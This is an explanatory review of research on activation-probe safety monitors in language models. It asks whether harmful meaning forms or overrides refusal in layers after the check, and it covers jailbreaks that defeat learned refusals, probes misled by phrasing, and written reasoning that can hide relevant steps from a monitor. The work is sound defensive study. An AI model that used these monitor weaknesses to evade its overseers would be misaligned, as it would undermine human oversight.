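# Whether safety checks on intermediate representations can be bypassed by later-layer transformations

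## How a safety check reads a model's layers

A safety check on intermediate representations is a detector that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a request, and flags activations that resemble those produced by harmful requests. Such checks usually read one layer, or a few, of a network with dozens of layers. The later layers continue the computation, and the last one produces the answer. Harmful meaning might therefore become readable only after the check, or it might be clearly readable at the check and still not stop the model from answering. Researchers have reported evidence for both possibilities, mostly from openly available models of modest size.

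### From tokens to the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out how these work. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This is the embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block gathers information from other positions in the text, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

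h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state, or activation, after layer l. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, which gives a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

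Each token in these models can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole input. The model in that paper has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A prompt of 100 tokens thus produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, and a check on one token at one layer reads 4,096 of them.

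### Training a probe

A safety check usually reads a layer with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe takes a measurement and does not influence the model.

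To build a safety check, a developer starts with labelled prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. The developer runs each prompt through the model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer l. Each token has its own hidden state, so the developer needs a rule for reducing them to a single vector or score. Cunningham and colleagues tried averaging over all tokens, but this diluted the signal from short harmful passages in long prompts. Taking the peak of a moving average of the token scores worked better.

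Training then finds a weight vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a single number b, such that the probe's output comes as close as possible to 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. In use, the check flags a prompt if

σ(w·h + b) > τ

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold.

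In a toy model with three numbers per hidden state, training might produce w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5. A harmful prompt gives h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). Then w·h = 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding b gives 1.0, and the score is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. A harmless prompt gives h = (0.2, 0.4, −0.6), so w·h + b = −0.58 and the score is about 0.36. With τ = 0.5 the check flags only the harmful prompt, but with τ = 0.8 it passes both.

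Developers differ on which layer to read, and the choice determines how much of the network comes after the check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes the work behind Google's deployed misuse probes, used a layer from the middle of the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) read only the final layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

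### Scores and errors

A check can err by flagging a harmless prompt (a false positive) or by passing a harmful one (missed harm). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.92, 0.73 and 0.41, and three harmless ones score 0.55, 0.36 and 0.08. At a threshold of τ = 0.5, the check misses one harmful prompt and flags one harmless one. Lowering τ to 0.4 catches all three harmful prompts but still flags one harmless one. Raising τ to 0.6 removes the false positive, but the check again misses one harmful prompt.

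The most common summary figure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The six prompts above form nine such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for simple probes on realistic data unlike their training data, and recommends them as a first line of defence that passes suspicious cases to a check that uses more compute.

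A check with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic and even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.982 on completed exchanges. They set its threshold to give 1% false positives on one set of safe examples. On the test set, the probe caught 89.6% of harmful responses, but its false-positive rate was 3.9%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the probe would raise roughly 435 false alarms for each harmful exchange it caught, compared with about 110 at the intended rate. To limit false alarms, Kramár and colleagues weighted those on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose their threshold. Cunningham and colleagues scored their classifiers only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and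 10%.

Developers use activation probes mainly because the model has already computed the activations in order to answer, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Guan and colleagues estimated that a specialised safety model reading the text needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a probe. Any additional information from the original run is a weaker reason to use probes. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors with access to that run beat the strongest alternative, which processed an altered copy of the transcript, by at most 0.014 AUROC.

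### The check and the model's own refusal

A probe with a threshold is an external check. It has its own weights, a developer can retrain it or adjust its threshold without changing the model, and separate software acts on the flag. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes this setup for AI agents, in which the probe uses the model's own forward pass and flags a malicious request before the agent acts.

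A chat model's learned refusal works differently. Developers train the model on examples and preferences until it tends to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights of the same layers that do everything else, rather than adding a separate module for refusals. The model refuses by giving a high probability to an opening such as "Sorry". The first token of the reply depends on the last layer at the last position, so computation in any layer can affect the refusal.

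Guan and colleagues found that a probe could still catch successful jailbreaks after a model had lost most of its learned refusal. A jailbreak is an input written to make a safety-trained model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Safety training cut the average success rate of one common jailbreak across three models from 41.1% to 2.7%. Further training on harmless data then raised the rate to 43.6%, so the learned refusal had largely gone. For one of these weakened models, blocking every response that a probe flagged cut the success rate, averaged over two jailbreaks, from 50.0% to 4.2%. That probe read the hidden states of a second, larger model to which the researchers had fed the finished conversations, so the result is evidence for the value of a separate check more than evidence about the weakened model's own layers.

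Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating a reading of harmfulness and a reading of refusal as the same thing. Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template, which puts a few standard tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template can both carry information about the whole request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, in three chat models, hidden states at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. The template tokens also affected refusal itself, since one Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% without them. Zhao and colleagues traced the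 confusion to earlier work, which had mostly read hidden states at the end of the template and interpreted them as representing harmfulness.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the distinction on 15 models, using their disagreements about which prompts to refuse. A score that follows the harm in a request should be similar across models, while one that follows a model's decision should change with that model's refusals. Scores from the end of the request mostly followed the harm, but scores from the end of the template did not.

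They also compared how well both readings and the models' own refusals detected harmful prompts. A refusal has no adjustable threshold, so they set each probe to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. On harmful prompts reworded to look innocent, the typical model refused 32%. Latent Guard, a published detector, caught 23% when reading at the end of the request and 44% when reading at the end of the template. The end-of-template reading, which caught more, mostly measured the model's own inclination to refuse. Part of its lead over the refusals came from replies that declined in unusual words, which the researchers' automatic count had misclassified as answers.

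### Late formation and late override

With the external check and the learned refusal kept apart, the question of whether later layers can get around a check takes two forms.

In late formation, harmful meaning becomes readable only in layers above the one the check reads. This threatens the external check, because the probe at layer l gives the prompt a low score and lets it pass, and the layers above then compute what it asks for. This resembles a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in computer security, where something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The learned refusal is less exposed because it draws on all the layers and can still respond to meaning that emerges late. Readability commonly increases with depth in neural networks. In one image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. For jailbreaks,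 He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *JailbreakLens* that most types scored as safe in roughly the first ten layers. Some types scored as harmful in later layers, and others never did.

In late override, harmful meaning is readable at the checked layer, but later layers steer the model to comply anyway. This threatens the model's learned refusal, but an external check at layer l has already returned its score. In the toy example, that score stays at 0.73 whatever the next twenty layers do to the vector. If something acts on the flag, the request stops there. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of override in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Their classifiers told malicious from normal inputs with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers and could also pick out jailbreak prompts. They concluded that jailbreaks leave this early separation intact and disrupt a later step,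 in the middle layers, that normally turns it into a refusal.

These two findings seem to contradict each other about the early layers, but a difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. He and colleagues trained their probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues included jailbreaks in the training data as a separate class, so their classifiers could have learned to detect the style of a jailbreak without detecting the harm in it. Whether harm is readable at a layer depends on the probe and its training. A low score could mean that the model misclassified the prompt as safe, as He and colleagues conclude, or that the probe was badly matched to the prompt.

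The results of Mishra and colleagues imply an exception to the division of threats. If a probe added as an external check actually measures the model's inclination to refuse, wording that weakens the refusal also lowers the probe's score. The check is then vulnerable to the same manipulation as the refusal it is meant to back up.

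## What the structure of a network allows and rules out

A transformer's wiring settles part of the question before anyone runs an experiment. Let x be the text that a model is processing, h the computation in the layers up to the check, and g the computation in all the layers above it. The whole model is then

f(x) = g(h(x))

and the safety check computes c(h(x)). In a 32-layer model with a check after layer 8, h covers layers 1 to 8, while g covers layers 9 to 32 and the final step that scores the vocabulary. The check and the later layers both start from h(x), and no connection leads from g back to c.

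A change confined to g therefore cannot alter the check's score on a given text, which is why late override leaves an external check's score intact. A developer could retrain layers 9 to 32, or replace their weights with random numbers, and c(h(x)) would stay the same.

The guarantee holds only if the input and the layers below the check stay the same. Fine-tuning commonly changes the weights of every layer, including those below the check, so measurement is needed to tell whether the harm signal has survived. A jailbreak changes x rather than the weights, so the check receives different hidden states and may return a different score. Changing g also changes the reply, which can affect the score if the check reads the reply as well as the request. The guarantee was strongest for the probe that Guan and colleagues tested on weakened models. It read a second model, so no change to the first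 could alter its score on a finished conversation.

The same equation also limits the check to what it can extract from h(x). If a harmful and a harmless prompt produced identical hidden states at layer 8, no check at that layer could tell them apart. The later layers could not either, since g would receive the same input in both cases.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, provided that the network uses smooth activation functions and starts from randomly drawn weights. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, trying vocabulary entries after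 the tokens already recovered until one reproduces the next hidden state exactly. The proof does not extend to models that use coarsely rounded numbers to save memory, but it makes implausible the reading of late formation in which layer 8 lacks the information a later layer uses to work out that a request is harmful.

### Information and usable information

Information theory has a general law to the same effect, the data processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y, so that the three form a chain X → Y → Z. Then

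I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For a safety check, the chain runs from the label (harmful or harmless) to the text, then to the hidden states at layer 8, and then to those at layer 20. Layer 20 cannot contain more information about the label than layer 8 does.

Alain and Bengio began their work on probes with the data processing inequality and pointed out that it is a poor guide to how useful a representation is. They printed the contents of an image file as hexadecimal digits next to the picture itself, which showed a lion. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to react.

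The inequality also applies only to the full state, meaning the hidden states at all token positions together, but many checks read a single position. The layer-20 state at position 60 can also depend on the layer-8 states at positions 1 to 59, because attention in the layers between can bring in content from them. Suppose a prompt names a substance in its first sentence and ends by asking how to make "it". At layer 8, the state at the last token might reflect little beyond the question. If attention at layer 12 copies the substance's name to that position, a probe on the last token could fail at layer 8 and succeed at layer 12, even though layer 8 already held the name at another position. In exact arithmetic, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last token's state alone almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but the trace of an early word may still be too faint or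 tangled for a probe to detect.

Reading every position only partly solves this problem. A probe that scores each token separately and averages the scores covers the whole prompt, but it can't detect that a word at position 5 reverses the meaning of a word at position 40 unless an earlier layer has already combined the two.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts from a set V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input X and assigns a probability to each possible label Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average error of the best predictor in the set:

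H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

The usable information is the amount by which access to X lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller sets the two can differ greatly, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But for a reader with limited computing power, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Computation can therefore increase usable information, though not mutual information. Later layers of a language model can similarly increase the information that a linear probe can use.

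Layers can make information easier for a linear probe to read even without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random initial weights. They also noted that training pushes only the last layer of a classifier towards a linearly readable form, and that readability in earlier layers is a by-product. A developer who puts a linear probe at an intermediate layer, such as layer 8, relies on that by-product.

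### The exclusive-or example

The smallest case in which a linear probe fails on information that is fully present is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a model's state at some layer holds two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 if the user asks how to stop something and 0 if they ask how to start it. The number b is 1 if that thing is a fire and 0 if it is a fire alarm. Starting a fire and disabling a fire alarm are harmful, while putting out a fire and switching on an alarm are harmless, so harm is a XOR b.

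| Request | a | b | Harmful? | ReLU(a+b) | ReLU(a+b−1) | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an alarm | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start a fire | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop an alarm | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop a fire | 1 | 1 | No | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b and flags the request if the result exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t for the harmful requests, and 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t for the harmless ones. The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, for example by flagging everything except "start an alarm".

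The same probe looks worse on other measures. The two harmful requests score w₁ and w₂, and the two harmless ones score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs have the same average, so one pair always lies within the range of the other. Counting ties as half, a harmful request therefore outscores a harmless one in half of the four comparisons, whatever the weights, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the four cases are equally common, the usable information for the kind of probe described earlier, which passes a weighted sum through σ, is zero bits, because its best possible output is a probability of 0.5 for every request. The mutual information between the state and the label is still one bit, since a and b together determine the label.

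One more layer removes the problem. A feed-forward block can use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Ma (2025), in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks*, goes through the standard textbook solution, in which a small ReLU layer handles the case that defeats every linear model. In the fire example, the block computes

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

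and adds the result to the state as a third number. As the last column of the table shows, this number is 1 for both harmful requests and 0 for both harmless ones. A linear probe that reads it gets every case right, with an AUROC of 1.0. The extra layer has added no information about the request, but it has raised the usable information from zero bits to one.

This is a small example of late formation. A probe with two ReLU units could have done the same calculation one layer earlier, so a developer whose linear probe fails at layer 8 could either move it to a higher layer or use a more powerful probe at the same layer. In principle, a richer set of probes can extract at least as much information, but it needs more training data to avoid fitting chance patterns in the sample. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates of usable information grows with the complexity of the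 set and shrinks as the number of examples rises.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is also an unusual case. *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, points out that there are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs, and that a linear classifier can compute all of them except XOR and its complement. A linear probe can apply a rule such as "harmful if the request mentions a weapon and asks for instructions", as long as the layer represents both parts.

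Combinations of features may be even easier for a linear probe to read in real hidden states, which hold thousands of numbers that earlier nonlinear layers have already mixed. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* started from experiments in which linear probes could read XORs that seemed to be of no use to the model. One participant suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, which would accidentally leave a readable trace of the combination. Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. In one, probes for the two separate features were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, the accuracy a probe gets by detecting only whether at least one of them is true. In a small model, Pythia-70m, XOR probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer, and only at step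 16,000 of training. These were quick, informal tests on features unrelated to harm, so they show that a combination can become readable by accident but give little idea of how often.

### How a late result travels

Suppose a 32-layer model reads a 50-token request. The safety check's probe reads layer 8, but harm first becomes readable to the probe at layer 20 of position 50. Whether the check can ever use the result at layer 20 depends on which parts of the network that result can reach.

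*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes attention as one of two channels between positions. Attention lets a layer read what the layer below it produced at the same or earlier positions. Layer 21 at position 51 can therefore use the result from layer 20 at position 50, and so can layer 21 at position 400. The result can then continue up through layer 32, but attention never carries it down to a lower layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows layers running upwards and tokens running to the right, and notes that hidden computation can only move up or right. The same holds in models that replace attention with recurrent blocks, which pass information from token to token within a layer.

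The other channel is the emitted token. The result at layer 20 can influence layers 21 to 32 at position 50, and through them the choice of the next token. That token becomes the input at position 51, and the check can read any consequence of the earlier result only after layers 1 to 8 have processed it. This channel is very narrow, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), whereas a hidden state may consist of 4,096 numbers.

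This limit can cause models to answer ordinary questions wrongly. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied queries such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", where a model must first identify the performer and then look up the spouse. If it identifies the performer too late, too few layers remain for the second step. The researchers took hidden states from later layers, inserted them into earlier layers at the same position and let the model continue. With the best choice of layers, this could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had evidently worked out something useful, but only after the layers that needed it.

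While a model reads a prompt, its later layers cannot pass information back to earlier layers through generated tokens, because the user has already written all the tokens. Information that first forms at layer 20 therefore cannot reach layer 8 at any position in the prompt. A longer prompt gives layer 8 more text to draw on, but the states there have still passed through only eight layers.

### Repeating the check during the reply

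Many systems could repeat a check at each generated token. Later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, so rerunning the same probe on the prompt's layer-8 states would return the same scores. The new evidence at layer 8 comes from the hidden states of the new tokens, which depend on those tokens and everything before them.

Running the layer 8 check on the reply as it is generated could still help a great deal. A request may hide its purpose well enough that layer 8 does not represent it in a usable form, but a helpful answer has to spell out the content. Once the later layers have produced plain instructions, those tokens pass through layer 8 in turn, and their purpose is easier to detect there. Opening words such as "Sure, here is" show that the model is complying but reveal little about the request, so the check may not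 flag the reply until part of it has been generated. Software that withholds the reply until the checks have finished can still prevent the user from seeing it. However, if the reply is as indirect as the request, its purpose may be just as hard to detect at each new token.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer send more of their intermediate results through tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long enough chains of reasoning must pass through this text, because it is the only way for results from later layers to reach earlier ones. A layer-8 check that runs on the reasoning can therefore benefit from conclusions formed at layer 20 or above many tokens earlier. The paper also warns that the written reasoning may contain only harmless-looking steps while other relevant reasoning stays in the hidden states.

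### Models that loop or feed states back

Some recent models run the same layers more than once, which makes "layer 8" ambiguous. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) defines the effective depth of a fully looped model as the number of distinct layers times the number of passes through them. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally uses four passes, so each token goes through 192 layer computations. Layer 8 runs as steps 8, 56, 104 and 152. A result that forms at layer 20 in the first pass can reach layer 8 in the second without the model emitting a token.

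The composition argument still holds for looped models if one counts steps instead of layers. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, explains that a looped model unrolls into a deeper ordinary stack whose later part reuses the weights of the first part. The developer of a check must then choose which pass it reads. Ouro has 192 steps, so a check at step 8 would leave 184 steps after it, while a check on the same layer in the fourth pass would leave 40.

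This may already matter for widely used models. Kahn reported in September 2026, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model, and that its researchers said they had limited how much they used it. Raschka considers the use of looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

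Other designs do give later layers a new way to pass information to earlier ones. Tirosh and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters that take the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely next tokens as a second input, alongside each generated token. This carries far more than 17 bits from the top of the stack to the bottom. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had earlier proposed letting every layer read a summary of all layers at previous positions. In such models, a result from layer 20 could reach a layer-8 check at the next position without appearing in the text. The check would have more information available, but a probe trained on an ordinary model's states might not be able to read it.

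### How much could happen after the check

There are also theoretical limits on what the layers after a check could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how many elementary operations could run one after another when a model computes a single token. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, at its maximum text length, the bound is 11,662. Most of that sequence would come after a check placed a quarter of the way through the layers, but a model may need only a small part of it to understand a request.

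*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out certain chains of L successive lookups if it is too small for the length of its input, specifically if H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). Here H is the number of attention heads, d the width, p the numerical precision, and n the input length. For eight layers and an input of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.000000003, and no working model is that small. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it does not identify any harmful request that the first eight layers of a real model could not work out.

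*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that models can be specially constructed so that no external filter using much less computation than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

None of these results measures how often harmful meaning forms late in real requests. A request with openly harmful wording may need almost no combining of facts, while one that resembles the fire example needs at least some. The proportions depend on the model, the probe and the users. Finding that a linear probe fails at one layer and succeeds at a higher one is not enough to measure them, because the lower probe may have had unsuitable training data. A stronger test would train linear and nonlinear probes on the same examples at each layer and apply them to new kinds of request. If only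 the nonlinear probe succeeds at layer 8, the harmful meaning is present there in a form that a linear check cannot use. If both fail at layer 8 and both succeed at layer 20, the case for late formation is much stronger.

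## Where harmful requests become readable, layer by layer

On undisguised harmful requests, probes usually score best in the middle layers or later. Probes on the last layer score only slightly worse than those on the best layer, and on some data a probe does well after a single layer. Researchers measure this by training a separate probe on each layer with the same labelled texts and plotting the scores against depth. The shape of the curve depends at least as much on the texts, the token position and the kind of probe as on the model.

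### Curves that rise with depth

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a linear probe on each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the probe flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They computed it separately for the harmful and harmless classes and averaged the two results. Across seven safety benchmarks, the middle layers did better than the others, including the last layer, and peaked at around 79%.

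Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, repeated the exercise with transcripts of AI agents using tools. F1 improved through the early layers of the same model, reached 80.9 at layer 22, or 61% of the way up, and fell to 79.0 at layer 36. Both papers offer the same explanation, that middle layers represent abstract meaning and the last layers convert it back into predictions about the next token. That is plausible, but the 1.9-point fall is weak evidence for it, because the 95% confidence interval for the layer-22 probe on test data was about 1.9 points either way. Agent transcripts also differ from plain requests because they include tool descriptions, actions and results.

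The decline near the top is small in other models too. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained linear probes on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They picked the best layer for each model using part of the training data, so the test set did not influence the choice. The probes' average AUROC was 0.941 at the best layer and 0.933 at the last. The gap ranged from zero in the eight-billion-parameter Llama to 0.015 in two of the Gemma models.

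In their paper on *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a steeper rise in probe accuracy, from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. However, they trained and tested those probes on 4,000 examples from a benchmark whose prompts use jailbreak disguises. The disguises may explain the low accuracy in early layers, so we can learn little from these results about how early a plain request becomes readable.

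Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked the strength of a harm signal instead of a probe's accuracy. At each layer l they computed a harmfulness direction

v(l) ∝ S⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_safe)

where the two μ's are the average hidden states of harmful and safe prompts, and S measures how much prompts with the same label differ from one another. Dividing by S gives less weight to features that vary widely within a class. A prompt's score at layer l is the cosine of the angle between its last-token hidden state and v(l), which lies between −1 and 1. In a 32-layer Llama model, harmful prompts scored near zero up to about layer 8, climbed steadily through the middle layers and ended at roughly 0.4 or more. Harmless prompts stayed flat or wavered around zero.

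The curve does not rule out a working check at layer 8 of this model, because scores near zero can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If harmful prompts scored 0.02 at some layer and harmless ones −0.02, and neither group varied by more than 0.005, a threshold at zero would separate them perfectly. Mohammad and Bayazıt also found that directions computed from different samples of prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.97 at every layer. This suggests that even the early layers hold a consistent difference between harmful and safe prompts, since the directions there should otherwise have been mostly noise. Their formal argument for the rise in scores does not show that a check at layer 8 would fail either, because it assumes that harmful prompts' scores grow with depth.

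### A curve that starts high

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues found that harmful texts become distinguishable early in Qwen3-4B. Their probes could detect almost nothing at the embedding layer, but they separated harmful from harmless texts strongly after layer 1 and almost perfectly in deeper layers.

| Study | Model | Texts | Token position | Measure | Shape of the curve |
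|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Prompts and responses from seven benchmarks | Average of all tokens | F1 | Peak near 79% in the middle layers, lower at the last |
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Agent transcripts from six benchmarks | Last token or average, whichever validated better | F1 | Peak of 80.9 at layer 22, 79.0 at the last |
| Sim and Park | Nine models, 1.2 to 70 billion parameters | Prompts from seven benchmarks | Last token of the prompt | AUROC | 0.941 at the best layer, 0.933 at the last |
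| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Prompts from WildGuardMix | Last token | Cosine with harmfulness direction | Near zero to layer 8, then a steady rise |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Sexual image captions and home scenes | Last token | AUROC | Strong from layer 1, near perfect later |

Three of the five rows come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain why only one of those three curves starts high. Liu and colleagues used small neural networks as probes instead of linear probes, which may explain part of the difference, but the texts probably matter more.

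For their harmful class, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 entries from NSFW-56k, a collection of captions that software had generated from explicit images on the web. For the harmless class, they had an OpenAI model write 1,000 sentences about the beauty of home life, each conveying warmth, comfort or happiness in at most 20 words. Neither class consists of requests. Liu and colleagues describe the harmless sentences as matched to the harmful ones in structure, to reduce the influence of vocabulary, but the instructions almost guarantee that the two classes use different words. A probe could tell them apart by detecting sexual or cosy terms, without any representation of harm.

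The jump at layer 1 fits this explanation. At the embedding layer, the last token might represent only a full stop, and the first attention block then adds information from the rest of the sentence. Even a crude average of the other words would distinguish a pornographic caption from one describing a family scene. On this reading, the jump shows where information about the other words first reaches the probed token, which may not be where the model computes whether the text is harmful.

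A test on different material also points to vocabulary. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on the same two classes, combining several layers of Qwen3-4B, and applied it to 5,350 labelled texts that included tweets and descriptions of harmful behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.60, not far above guessing. It flagged nearly every text, and because most of the texts were harmful, its accuracy was 84.4%, about what flagging all of them would have given.

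### How far vocabulary alone can go

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained a baseline linear classifier on the embeddings of their Llama model, before any layer has run. It scored an F1 of 93.1 on HarmBench and 96.4 on SimpleSafetyTests, compared with 97.6 and 98.4 for their own detector, which used all 32 layers. These two benchmarks were published as collections of harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags too many prompts still does well on them. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The embedding classifier still scored 89.6 there, against 93.7 for the full detector. On ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot, it scored only 52.8, against 64.9.

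*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with an even simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Most of the classifier's accuracy scores exceeded 95%, while probes on the last layer exceeded 98%. For both methods, the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

They then changed what the prompts asked for but kept the phrasing, so a request to make a bomb, for example, became a request to make bread. The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the data. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to remove the telltale phrasing, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly, and often nearly all. These probes read the last layer, so late checks can still learn superficial cues such as phrasing, even with 35 more layers below them.

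The same probes also failed on harmful prompts from other collections. One trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 99.4% on data like its training data but recognised only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench. Guessing would have done far better, so the probe must have learned a feature that misled it on HarmBench. One likely explanation is that it learned to tell questions from instructions, since its harmful examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly instructions. HarmBench's harmful prompts are mostly instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

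These results reflect the probes' training data, and the hidden states may still contain a better signal. If every "how to" prompt in the training set is harmful, training doesn't teach a probe to separate instructions for making a bomb from instructions for baking bread, even if the model represents the difference clearly. Broader data helps, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. Sim and Park trained probes on six benchmarks at a time and tested them on the seventh. The best single layer had an average AUROC of 0.842, well below the 0.941 on benchmarks included in training but much better than guessing.

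### Rewording prompts in Olmo

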